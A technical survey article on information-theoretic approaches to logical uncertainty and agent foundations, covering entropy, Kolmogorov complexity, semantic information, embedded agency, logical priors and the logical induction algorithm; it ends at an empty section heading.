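# Information-theoretic approaches to logical uncertainty and agent foundations

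## What information theory measures and what it leaves out

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures uncertainty, and reductions in uncertainty, in bits. Claude Shannon founded it in 1948 to find the fewest binary digits that can carry a message to a receiver who does not know in advance which message is coming. His answer depends only on the probabilities of the possible messages, and engineers now use it throughout data compression and communication.

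Shannon's theory leaves out logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from known premises or what a known program will output. Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic may still not know the factors of a 600-digit number. The theory is also of little help in analyzing an agent that is part of the world it is trying to predict. The study of what such agents are and how they could reason well is called agent foundations. Since about 2012, researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) and related fields have tried to extend information theory to both subjects.

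### Bits, programs and priors

Let X be a random variable that takes the value x with probability p(x). Its entropy, H(X) = Σ p(x) log 1/p(x) with logarithms to base 2, is the expected number of bits needed to record the outcome. The suit of a card drawn from a shuffled pack has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) states Shannon's theorem relating entropy to code length for codes in which no codeword is the beginning of another. The best such code has an average length between H(X) and H(X) + 1 bits.

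Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average number of bits needed to specify X after learning Y. If X is the suit of a randomly drawn playing card and Y is its colour, H(X) is 2 bits and H(X|Y) is 1 bit, because each colour leaves two equally likely suits. Mutual information is the difference, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), which is 1 bit in this example. It is symmetric and never negative, but because it is an average, a particular observation can still leave an observer less certain about X.

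The relative entropy D(f‖g) = Σ f(x) log f(x)/g(x) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes that follow the distribution f with a code designed for g. If a coin lands heads three times in four, a code designed for a fair coin uses about 0.19 more bits per toss than the best code for that coin.

Unlike these quantities, which are defined for probability distributions, Kolmogorov complexity is defined for a single object. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string x and halts. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. To print the first million binary digits of π, a program needs a fixed routine for computing π plus about 29 bits to specify "one million". A million coin flips almost always require about a million bits, since fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more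 than ten bits. If a computable distribution has a short description, the expected Kolmogorov complexity of its outcomes is close to its entropy. No program computes K(x) for every x, although a program can approach it from above by finding ever shorter programs that output x.

A two-part code splits a description into a model and the data encoded with that model, and models can be compared by the total length. For a string of 1,000 bits with 100 ones in no apparent order, stating the number of ones takes about 10 bits, and encoding the string with a code that uses the resulting proportion takes about 469 more. The total is about 479 bits, compared with 1,000 for a literal copy, so including the model shortens the description. A more elaborate model would shorten it further only if it saved more bits in the second part than it added to the first.

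Description length can also be used to assign probabilities before seeing any data. The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, is the distribution over a universal computer's outputs when coin flips determine its program. Up to a constant factor, it gives x the probability 2^(−K(x)), so a string whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a probability of roughly one in a million. The prior is called "universal" because, for any computable distribution f, it gives every string at least about 2^(−K(f)) times the probability that f gives it. A predictor that uses the prior therefore has a total log loss at most about K(f) bits higher than that of f, however long the data sequence is.

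Shannon's and Kolmogorov's theories both limit how much computation can increase mutual information. By the data-processing inequality, I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;T(Y)) for any function T, so deterministic processing of Y cannot raise the information that Y carries about X, because a function can only rename or merge values. For example, a playing card carries 2 bits about its suit, but its colour carries only 1, and no calculation on the colour can recover the other. The corresponding result for individual strings, which Grünwald and Vitányi credit to Leonid Levin, is much harder to prove. It states that running x and y through programs f and g raises their mutual information by at most K(f) + K(g), plus a constant. A simpler fact, that H(Y|X) = 0 if Y = T(X), matters for logical uncertainty because it implies that, by Shannon's measure, anyone who knows a program and its input has nothing to learn from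 the output.

### Knowing the premises without the conclusion

In *Two Puzzles About Computation*, the computer scientist Samson Abramsky (2014) asks why anyone computes. The obvious answer, he says, is to gain information that one did not have, but the program and the input already imply the output.

A finite calculation would settle whether the 10^100th binary digit of π is 1, but known methods would take more steps than any physical computer could carry out. A sensible person asked to bet on the digit would therefore take even odds, just like someone who lacks one bit of information. Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity don't measure this uncertainty because neither counts running time. The digit's value follows from the definition of π, so probability theory must assign probability 1 or 0 to its being 1, and the entropy is 0 bits in both cases. The digit's Kolmogorov complexity is also low,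 since a few lines of code and the number 10^100 are enough to specify it.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives two practical examples of the same thing. The first is the pseudorandom generator, an everyday program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of random-looking bits. If a 256-bit seed yields a million bits, the entropy of the output is at most 256 bits. Yet if the standard conjectures of cryptography hold, no efficient algorithm without the seed can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. The second is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, without studying human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, so by either classical measure the trained network contains very little information. Finzi and colleagues write that calling its superhuman play almost no learning "is clearly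 missing the mark".

These results assume logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The assumption follows from the standard representation of knowledge, in which an agent knows a statement if it holds in every possible world the agent cannot rule out. A theorem holds in all possible worlds, so the agent knows it. And if φ and "φ implies ψ" both hold in every world the agent cannot rule out, then ψ does too, so the agent also knows ψ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014) gives these as two axioms of the usual logic of knowledge. Assigning probabilities to possible worlds creates the same problem, because a theorem holds in every world and therefore gets probability 1.

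In algorithmic information theory, any single theorem, however deep, contains almost no information, but one result shows that an infinite set of mathematical truths can contain an infinite amount. Gödel proved that no algorithm can list a complete and consistent set of truths that extends Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Levin strengthened this by constructing an infinite sequence about which every such set contains infinite information. By a version of the data-processing inequality, neither calculation nor coin-flipping can create mutual information, so any method that combines them has at most a vanishing chance of producing such a set.

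### Can a deduction inform?

Shannon treated the meaning of messages as irrelevant to engineering. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, the philosophers Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) tried to account for it. Their running example is a census that records only whether each of three people is male or female and young or old, which gives 64 possible results. A sentence carries more information the more results it excludes. If all 64 have equal weight, "a is female" holds in 32 of them and carries 1 bit, while "a is a young man and b is a young woman" holds in 4 and carries 4 bits. A logical truth excludes nothing and carries 0 bits. Any sentence that one can derive from a set of premises also carries 0 bits relative to those premises.

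Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted that, in their theory, "17 × 19 = 323" carries no semantic information, and neither does the theorem that the three medians of a triangle meet in a point, given the axioms of geometry. The theory describes an "ideal" receiver who has a perfect memory and knows all of logic and mathematics, and they compared it to the physics of ideal gases. They allowed that such sentences might inform some people a great deal in another sense, which they called psychological, but they did not try to measure that.

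The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka called it a "scandal of deduction" that philosophy could not explain how deduction provides information, and in 1970 he proposed an explanation. He sorted descriptions of possible worlds by how many layers of "for every" and "there is" they use. Some descriptions contain contradictions that appear only when one expands them with further layers. Enough expansion exposes any contradiction, but no algorithm can decide for every description whether it contains one. Hintikka's depth information excludes all contradictory descriptions from the start, while his surface information counts them as possible until a deduction exposes the contradiction. A proof can therefore add surface information without changing depth information.

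This is the right kind of answer because it lets a reasoner be uncertain between possibilities even when some of them are impossible. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that only a fragment of the deductions in full first-order logic gets a value above zero, and that every deduction in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", still gets zero. The zero for propositional logic is hard to accept, because checking a formula with 300 variables by brute force means going through 2^300 cases, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and no known method is fast on all such formulas. Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi took up the propositional case in 2009. *A quantitative approach to semantic informativity* (de Araújo, 2014) reports that they used ideas from computational complexity to separate informative deductions from uninformative ones.

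Abramsky thinks that an appeal to complexity comes too early, because one should say what an inference does for the reasoner before asking what resources it takes. He suggests that computing makes implicit knowledge explicit. For example, multiplying turns "3 × 5", which describes a number, into the numeral "15". But he sees a difficulty here too, because factoring 15 is also useful and runs the other way. Which direction counts as a gain seems to depend on the user.

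The dispute is over whether the missing quantity is a property of the sentence or of the reasoner. Hintikka looked for an objective measure, and Abramsky would like one too. Finzi and colleagues instead define information relative to an observer with a given amount of computing power. Most of the work in AI alignment makes the same choice in some form, and it seems the better one, because the 10^100th digit of π is uncertain only to reasoners who cannot compute it.

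### A receiver that reasons

The most direct attempt to put deduction into Shannon's own model is *Breaking through the classical Shannon entropy limit*, a 2025 preprint by Lastras, Trager and colleagues from IBM Research, Purdue University and the Centaur AI Institute. In its example, a receiver learns that cows eat grass and that the sender's pet does not, and can then prove that the pet is not a cow, so the sender doesn't have to transmit that conclusion.

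The full treatment is by Lastras, Lenchner and colleagues (2026), in *New fundamental limits incorporating logical reasoning into Shannon's information theory*. There is a finite set of models, meaning complete ways the world could be, and each sentence corresponds to the set of models in which it is true. The sender, Alice, knows a sentence S. The receiver, Bob, knows a weaker sentence R. Alice wants Bob to be able to prove a query Q that follows from S. Write p_S, p_Q and p_R for the expected fractions of models in which each sentence is true. The main theorem puts the smallest achievable cost, in bits per model, at Λ(p_S, p_R − p_Q), where

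Λ(a, b) = a log (a+b)/a + b log (a+b)/b.

For any distribution, some scheme achieves this figure, up to a term that vanishes as the number of models grows. The proof that no scheme can do better requires extra independence assumptions.

With ten true-or-false variables there are 1,024 models. Suppose Bob knows nothing, S is true in 15% of the models and Q is true in half. Encoding the models of Q takes about 1,024 bits and encoding those of S takes about 624, but the theorem's limit is about 519. Bob needs a sentence that is true wherever S is true and false wherever Q is false. The saving comes from the remaining 35% of models, where the sentence can be true or false, so Alice can pick whichever suitable sentence takes the fewest bits to send. As a result, Bob can usually prove more than Q. In tests on ten-variable problems, the group's practical codes beat standard file compressors by whole-number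 factors. Lastras and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gap arises because an ordinary compressor has to reproduce the sentence exactly.

But the model assumes the reasoning ability that is in question. Bob's reasoning device either proves a query or establishes that no proof exists, and the model counts only the bits that the two parties exchange, not the computation. As Q weakens until it adds nothing to R, which Bob already knows, p_R − p_Q goes to 0, and so does Λ. A query that Bob could already derive therefore requires no communication, however long the proof takes, which matches Carnap and Bar-Hillel's conclusion. The theory shows how a sender can exploit a receiver who reasons perfectly, but it doesn't measure what a slower receiver would gain from being told the answer.

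### Agents inside the world they model

Whoever draws Shannon's diagram of a source, a channel and a receiver stands outside all three. Most theories of rational action similarly place the agent outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, is also outside its environment. It uses the universal prior to weigh every computable environment, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it could not exist in any of the environments it considers.

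Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, is a robot inside the world she acts on. They list four ways in which an embedded agent like her differs from Alexei: she has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her.

The usual account of learning does not work for an agent smaller than its world. In that account, a Bayesian reasoner starts with a collection of complete hypotheses about the world and drops those that the evidence contradicts. But an agent with n bits of memory has at most 2^n internal states, so it cannot give a separate one to each state of a world that takes more than n bits to describe. It also cannot hold a full model of a world that includes it, since it would then have to hold a full model of itself. In general, the true hypothesis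 is missing from its collection. Bayesian prediction keeps some guarantees in that situation, but the agent's estimates of hidden quantities may be badly wrong and its beliefs may oscillate forever, a weakness that affects universal induction too.

Logical uncertainty makes this worse. Emmy might know the true laws of physics and still be unable to work out what they imply for tomorrow. To test a hypothesis against an observation, she needs the probability that the hypothesis gives to that observation, and finding it may take more computation than she has. Demski and Garrabrant explain that she can't solve this by treating mathematics like any other evidence and updating on each theorem as its proof arrives. No computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so she begins without a correct hypothesis and her beliefs oscillate. Logical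 induction, a 2016 algorithm that Garrabrant helped develop, was an early attempt to do better.

The lack of a fixed output channel also causes problems in simple decisions. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. If it knows its own code well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, then calculating the expected value of taking the $5 involves dividing by a probability of zero. Mutual information also fails to capture how the payoff depends on the action, because a variable whose value is certain has entropy 0, so the action and the payoff share 0 bits.

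An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities can still choose $5 over $10. Suppose it searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Given a long enough search, it takes the $5. To see why, let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If P were provable, the agent would find the proof and take the $5. P would then be true, because its first half would hold and the condition in its second half would be false. The agent's logic can therefore prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, a logical system that proves this also proves P, so the agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

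### What researchers hoped to gain

One hope was to know when two models mean the same thing. People value tables, chairs and other people, but a description of the world in terms of particles contains none of these. If an agent's goal refers to objects that its improved model no longer contains, the agent faces what Demski and Garrabrant call an ontological crisis. (An ontology here is the set of variables or concepts used to express an agent's model.) Mutual information is a natural tool for this problem because it does not depend on how the variables in either model are named. If one could state exactly when a variable in one model carries the same information as a variable in another, one could transfer a goal between the models.

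Another aim was to detect agents. Natural systems don't come with their inputs and outputs marked, so a theory of agency has to find them. Researchers have looked for signs of agency that can be measured in bits, such as how improbable an outcome a system reliably brings about. They also wanted to explain what neural networks do. Anyone who has a network's weights can compute its output on any one input, but nobody can run it on all of them. Whether the network ever behaves in some dangerous way is therefore a clear example of logical uncertainty, since the answer is unknown even though the program is known.

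Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, where Demski and Garrabrant wrote *Embedded Agency*. In 2024 the institute turned to policy and public communication and stopped supporting its agent foundations team, and the research is now spread across small groups and independent researchers. The Alignment Research Center, also in Berkeley, works on heuristic explanations, revisable estimates of what a computation does. John Wentworth and David Lorell study the variables that different agents' models should have in common. University groups have arrived at related questions through machine learning. Finzi and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and New York University, began by asking what makes training data valuable.

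## Probabilities for unproved statements from description length and maximum entropy

One way to represent logical uncertainty is to give every mathematical statement a probability, including statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Information theory offers two ways to choose these probabilities. The first is to favour statements with short descriptions, much as the universal prior favours strings with short programs. The second is to choose the probabilities with the most entropy among those that fit what the reasoner already knows. Researchers tried both between 2012 and 2018, and had trouble mainly with how a reasoner should revise its probabilities when a new proof arrives.

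### Coherence and Gaifman's theorem

Let T be a theory, such as Peano arithmetic, and let P assign each sentence in its language a number between 0 and 1. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) calls P coherent if every theorem of T has probability 1, and P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever T proves that φ and ψ are not both true. It follows that P(φ) + P(not φ) = 1, and that a sentence is never more probable than its consequences.

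In 1964 Haim Gaifman showed that a coherent assignment amounts to a probability distribution over the complete and consistent extensions of T, each of which proves or disproves every sentence. P(φ) is the total probability of the extensions that contain φ. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, states the same result in terms of models, with P(φ) as the probability that φ is true in a randomly chosen model of T. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's census, with its 64 weighted results, is a finite case.

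This kind of P is still logically omniscient. It can represent uncertainty about which model of Peano arithmetic is the real one, as Yuan explains, but it can't represent uncertainty about the output of a program that halts, because a record of the run is a proof of the output.

No program can calculate a coherent P for arithmetic. If one could, a program q could use it to calculate the probability of "q outputs 1", then output 0 if that probability is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. If q outputs 0, arithmetic refutes "q outputs 1", but P gave it more than 1/2. If q outputs 1, arithmetic proves the sentence, but P gave it 1/2 or less. P is incoherent in both cases. But a program can approximate some coherent assignments by producing a series of estimates for each sentence that converges to the sentence's probability.

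### Demski's random theories

Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) builds theories out of random sentences. A simple random grammar produces sentences one at a time, short ones more often. The process keeps each sentence unless it contradicts those already kept, and continues forever. The probability of a sentence is the probability that the process eventually keeps it.

The result is coherent. A provable sentence never contradicts a consistent set, so the process eventually adds it. Once the process has added A, it can't add "not A" or anything that would rule out a consequence of A, so it eventually adds those consequences too.

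Nobody can run this process exactly, because no algorithm can always confirm that a set of sentences is consistent. Demski approximates it by sampling. To estimate P(A), a program draws sentences until it gets A or "not A". After each draw, it searches for a contradiction for time t and discards the last sentence if it finds one. After each run, it raises t and starts again. The program finds any given contradiction once t is large enough, so the share of runs that end in A converges to P(A).

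Paul Christiano, then a student at Berkeley, found a flaw in how this prior handles statistics. Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a December 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the problem. Let φ(1), φ(2) and so on be logically unrelated statements, and suppose the reasoner learns that exactly 90% of the first 10^100 are true. Each one should then have a probability of about 0.9. But Demski's process tends to reach the statements with short names first. It tosses a fair coin for each statement until 10^99 have come up false, which takes about 2 × 10^99 tosses, and then has to declare the rest true. So φ(1) gets a probability of about 0.5, and so does φ(c) for any enormous number c with a short formula.

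A reader of *Results from MIRI's December Workshop* objected that the φ's are symmetric, so correct conditioning must give each of them probability 0.9. That would be right if the 90% claim could come true only through the individual coin tosses, but the claim is itself a sentence, so the process can also draw it directly. The reply in the same discussion demonstrates the flaw with three statements a, b and c, and a sentence q meaning "exactly one of a, b and c is true". If the process settles a first, then q, then b and c, the probability of a given q is 1/2, while b and c get 1/4 each. Symmetry would have given each of them 1/3.

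### Minimum relative entropy

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) started from a list of properties that a good prior should have. They wanted a reasoner to be able to learn a general law from its instances, and they found that this requires two conditions. The Gaifman condition is that the probability of "every x has property F" equals the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n nameable objects all have it. The Cournot condition is that a sentence has a probability above 0 if it is true in at least one model where any two different functions differ on some object that the language can name.

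A law implies its instances, so the probability of the law given its first n instances is P(law) / P(first n instances). As n grows, the denominator falls towards the numerator under the Gaifman condition, and the numerator is positive under the Cournot condition, so the ratio goes to 1. For example, suppose a law has a prior probability of 10% and, if it is false, each instance independently has probability 1/2 of being true. Ten confirmed instances then raise the law's probability to about 99%.

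When the reasoner already has probabilities for some sentences, Hutter and colleagues consider all the distributions that match them and choose the one with the smallest relative entropy to the prior. If the prior is uniform, this is also the matching distribution with the highest entropy. For example, suppose the four truth assignments to statements A and B are equally likely, and the reasoner comes to believe "A or B" with probability 0.9. The method gives probability 0.3 to each of the three assignments where "A or B" holds and 0.1 to the fourth, so P(A) rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

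The prior describes an ideal reasoner, and no program can calculate it. In arithmetic, where the nameable objects are 0, 1, 2 and so on, no program can even approximate it, because the Gaifman condition forces P to give probability 1 to every true sentence. If a program's estimates converged to P, a formula of arithmetic could describe that limit and so pick out exactly the true sentences. Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula exists.

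### A reasoner with a finite list

Christiano's 2014 proposal was for a reasoner with limited computing power. The main difficulty, according to MIRI's *New report* (June 2014), was to relax logical consistency enough for such a reasoner without losing useful inferences. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* lays out a simplified version in four steps:

1. Choose a finite list of sentences, along with their negations.
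2. Impose consistency conditions that a program can check quickly for pairs of sentences. For example, a sentence and its double negation must have the same probability.
3. Give each sentence a starting weight that is larger for shorter sentences.
4. Find the probabilities that satisfy the conditions and have the lowest cross-entropy with the starting weights, meaning that they fit those weights as closely as possible.

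A computer can carry out all four steps, and MIRI's summary calls the algorithm tractable. The reasoner can remain uncertain about a theorem if the conditions in step 2 are too weak to force its probability to 1. Hahn's note similarly requires two equivalent sentences to have equal probabilities only if the proof of their equivalence can be written using sentences on the list. Such a reasoner might fully accept the axioms of arithmetic and still be unsure of a theorem whose proof uses sentences outside the list.

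The probabilities of a sentence and its negation must add up to 1, so with nothing else to go on each gets 1/2, however long the sentence is. Length matters when there are more than two options. Suppose a list contains only three sentences, exactly one of which is true, with starting weights in the ratio 4:2:1. Minimising cross-entropy gives them probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Demski's process gives the same figures, because the first of the three that it draws rules out the other two. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* notes this convergence but expresses unease about the weights, since it is not clear what information would lead a reasoner to think longer sentences are less likely to be true. The probabilities also depend on which sentences are on the list. Participants in the 2013 workshop wanted them to approach a coherent limit as the list grew, whatever the order in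 which sentences were added.

### Misleading a reasoner with true theorems

So far the reasoner's knowledge has been fixed. Adding a new proof by conditioning on it is dangerous, although it is the obvious method. Conditioning discards every truth assignment that the proof rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

If the four truth assignments to A and B are again equally likely, P(A) = 1/2. Learning "A implies B" rules out the assignment where A is true and B is false. A is true in only one of the remaining three, so P(A) falls to 1/3. If the reasoner instead learns that A implies each of n separate statements, the count changes. When A is true, all n must be true, which leaves one assignment. When A is false, they can take any values, which leaves 2^n. So P(A) = 1/(1 + 2^n), or about 0.1% for n = 10. If n separate statements each imply A, P(A) rises to 2^n/(1 + 2^n).

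Each implication from A halves the odds of A, and each implication to A doubles them. Someone who chooses which true implications to reveal can therefore lower P(A) to 0.1% with ten implications from A, then raise it to 99.9% with twenty implications to A, and can keep alternating until there are no more suitable implications to reveal.

If a reasoner's probabilities are computable, a manipulator can always find another theorem that lowers the reasoner's probability for a sentence A. Learning "A implies B" multiplies the odds of A by P(B|A), so the manipulator needs a theorem B with P(B|A) at most 1/2. Since B is a theorem, "A implies B" is one too. *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, also by Demski, proves that such a B always exists, using an argument due mainly to Scott Garrabrant. If there were none, the reasoner's probabilities given A would separate all provable sentences from all refutable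 ones, which no computable assignment can do. Using "not A" in place of A raises the probability of A instead. Demski compares this to learning of the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that the axiom of choice lets one cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. This theorem about what the axiom implies makes some people doubt the axiom.

The manipulator tells the truth but always leaves out part of it. Because B is a theorem, "A implies B" and "not A implies B" are both true, and together they are equivalent to B. In the uniform example, learning B leaves P(A) at 1/2. One of Demski's readers suggested that if a source always supplied both implications, the probability would stay within a limited range. Someone else, at MIRI, suggested that the reasoner should allow for how the source selects its proofs, as one would if a person were picking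 which balls to show from a pit of coloured balls. Demski did not yet have a good way to model this. The main worry is that a reasoner searching for its own proofs, without a hostile teacher, could find them in a misleading order and end up badly wrong about a statement that it would later prove or refute.

### Eisenstat's prior and its price

Sam Eisenstat found a way to limit the damage, which Demski presented in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). The method reuses Demski's random sequence of sentences with two changes. First, the process checks only for contradictions that a truth table can expose, so a computer can calculate the probabilities to any desired accuracy. Second, the order of the sequence represents the order in which the reasoner will learn things. If the tenth thing the reasoner learns is a proof of S, it conditions on "the tenth sentence is S", not just on S.

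Let μ(S) be the chance that the random grammar produces S on a given draw. Until the reasoner has learned enough to settle S, the next sentence drawn could be S, so the probability of S is at least μ(S). The next sentence could also be "not S", so the probability is at most 1 − μ(not S). If both chances are 1 in 1,000, the probability of S stays between 0.1% and 99.9% for any selection of theorems that leaves S unsettled. In the uniform example, by contrast, twenty implications were enough to lower the probability below one in a million.

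The probabilities also converge, and the limit depends on which sentences the reasoner eventually learns but not on the order in which it learns them. For any sentence S that the reasoner never settles, there is a finite set of unsettled sentences, including S, large enough that the process will almost certainly draw S or "not S" before it draws any unsettled sentence outside the set. After some finite time, the reasoner has learned every logical relation within the set that it will ever learn. A later theorem that links S to a sentence outside the set can then barely change the probability of S. If the reasoner eventually learns every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limit is fully coherent.

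The probabilities of all but finitely many sentences can still swing across almost the whole range from 0 to 1, as a commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* pointed out. The chances μ(S) add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a chance above 1%. The reasoner also never learns that it is being steered, because it expects the next theorem to come from the same fixed distribution, however one-sided the theorems so far have been.

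Checking only truth tables means the prior gives some probability to situations with hidden contradictions. But every computable prior has this defect. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* observes that any computable distribution gives the fully consistent outcomes a total probability of zero, which agrees with Levin's result about complete and consistent extensions of arithmetic.

### Sawin and Demski's theorem

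In July 2013, Will Sawin and Demski proved a more general limitation involving Π1 and Π2 statements. A Π1 statement has the form "every number passes this test", such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". A program must be able to carry out the test on any one number. A Π2 statement has the form "for every n there is an m such that n and m together pass this test", such as "above every number there are two primes that differ by 2". According to MIRI's *New report* (December 2014), if a computable reasoner becomes certain in the limit of every true Π1 statement as it sees more of that statement's instances, and also satisfies some plausible coherence conditions, then it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π2 statements.

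In outline, the argument starts with a false Π2 statement, for which some n has no m that works. "No m works for this n" is a true Π1 statement, so its probability goes to 1 and the probability of the Π2 statement goes to 0. Suppose every true Π2 statement had a limiting probability of at least 1%. A program could then guess "true" whenever the reasoner's current estimate was above 0.5% and "false" otherwise, and its guesses would eventually settle on the right answer for every Π2 statement. Computability theory shows that no program can do this, even one that may change its guess any finite number of times. So some true Π2 statements must have limiting probabilities below 1%, and the same reasoning works for any other positive threshold.

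The earlier constructions avoid this result in different ways. Demski's 2012 prior never becomes certain of a true Π1 statement that its axioms cannot prove, because the process might draw either the statement or its negation first. Seeing more instances doesn't change the statement's probability, since the instances are provable and already have probability 1. The prior of Hutter and colleagues does become certain of such statements and doesn't reject true Π2 statements, but no program can approximate it in arithmetic.

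For a practical reasoner, being wrong in the limit about statements that its axioms never settle might not matter. It does need good estimates for statements that it could settle but hasn't yet, and convergence doesn't guarantee them. A program can assign a theorem any probability until it finds the proof, then switch to 1, and still converge to a coherent limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues addressed this with a requirement called inductive coherence, which applies to the estimates made along the way. If a program can list theorems quickly, reaching the nth in time polynomial in n, then the reasoner's estimate for the nth theorem at stage n must approach 1, even if the proofs lengthen too fast for the reasoner to have found them by then. Similarly, if a fast program lists groups of three sentences and exactly one in each group is provably true, the sum of the three estimates must approach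 1.

They proved that a variant of Demski's prior meets the requirement. The variant draws random programs that print sentences, so a single draw can assert an infinite pattern. Each estimate may take exponential time or longer to calculate. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* also sketches an argument, with an acknowledged gap, that the variant learns less well from ordinary observations than the universal prior. Later in 2016, Garrabrant and others replaced inductive coherence with a stronger requirement based on a betting market.

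## Logical induction as a computable predictor for mathematics

A useful predictor for mathematics must assign sensible probabilities to statements before proofs are found. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) expresses this requirement as a condition about betting and gives an algorithm that meets it.

Betting arguments for probability theory go back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. They showed that if someone's probabilities break the usual rules, a bookmaker can sell that person a set of bets (a "Dutch book") that loses money whatever happens. This standard is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker can win by knowing a single theorem that the other person doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore limited the bookmaker's computing power.

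### The criterion

Each day the reasoner names a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence and agrees to buy or sell shares at that price. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so the price on day n, written P_n(φ), serves as the reasoner's probability for φ. A deductive process also outputs a list of theorems that grows each day. For example, by day n it might have output every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

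A trader is a program that produces a strategy on each day n. The strategy is a formula for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given all prices up to and including that day's. The program must be efficiently computable, meaning that it finishes in time polynomial in n. The formula must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

A trader's holdings are hard to value while many sentences are unsettled, so they are valued in every plausible world. A plausible world is an assignment of true and false to sentences that respects the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called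 a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader never risks more than $5 and gains 50 cents every day after that, so the reasoner fails the criterion.

A trader can also profit from sentences that will never be proved or disproved. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader spends $5 on ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. Once the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, at least one of φ and ψ is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that valuing shares this way makes the prices behave like probabilities of truth. If shares paid out only on a proof, the prices would be estimates of provability, and the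 prices of an unprovable sentence and its negation would not have to add up to $1.

The criterion also rules out a trivial method described in Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)*: give every sentence probability 1/2 until someone proves or refutes it. Under that rule, a share in each of the ten sentences "this digit of π is 0", "this digit of π is 1" and so on costs 50 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $5 in total, wait for the deductive process to settle the digit, pay out $1 and repeat this with another digit.

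### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute a logical inductor for any deductive process. The program first lists traders. No program can tell in general which programs run in polynomial time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial and stops each program after the number of steps its polynomial allows. If the program hasn't output a valid strategy by then, that trader makes no trades that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears in this list.

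For each trader and each whole number b, the algorithm then makes a copy with a budget of $b and scales down the copy's trades so that it cannot lose more than $b in any plausible world. If a trader exploits the market, its losses are bounded, so one of its copies has a large enough budget to cover them and also exploits the market.

Next, the algorithm combines the copies into a single trader, called the trading firm. The copy of the kth trader with budget b gets weight 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the copies' losses cost the firm at most $2 in total, so if any copy gained without limit, the firm would too.

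The algorithm must now find prices that the firm cannot exploit. An adjustment rule raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, while keeping it between $0 and $1. The firm's trades depend continuously on the prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it cannot profit in any world. Since these prices may be irrational, the algorithm searches for rational prices at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The firm's total gain then stays below $1, so it does not exploit the market, and therefore no efficiently computable trader does.

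Continuity matters most for sentences about the market itself. Let χ be the sentence "today's price of χ is below 50 cents". A share in χ is worth $1 if today's price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or above, no price would be stable. A continuous strategy must pass through zero between buying and selling, so at some price the trader does nothing, and that price is stable.

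### A mispriced digit of π

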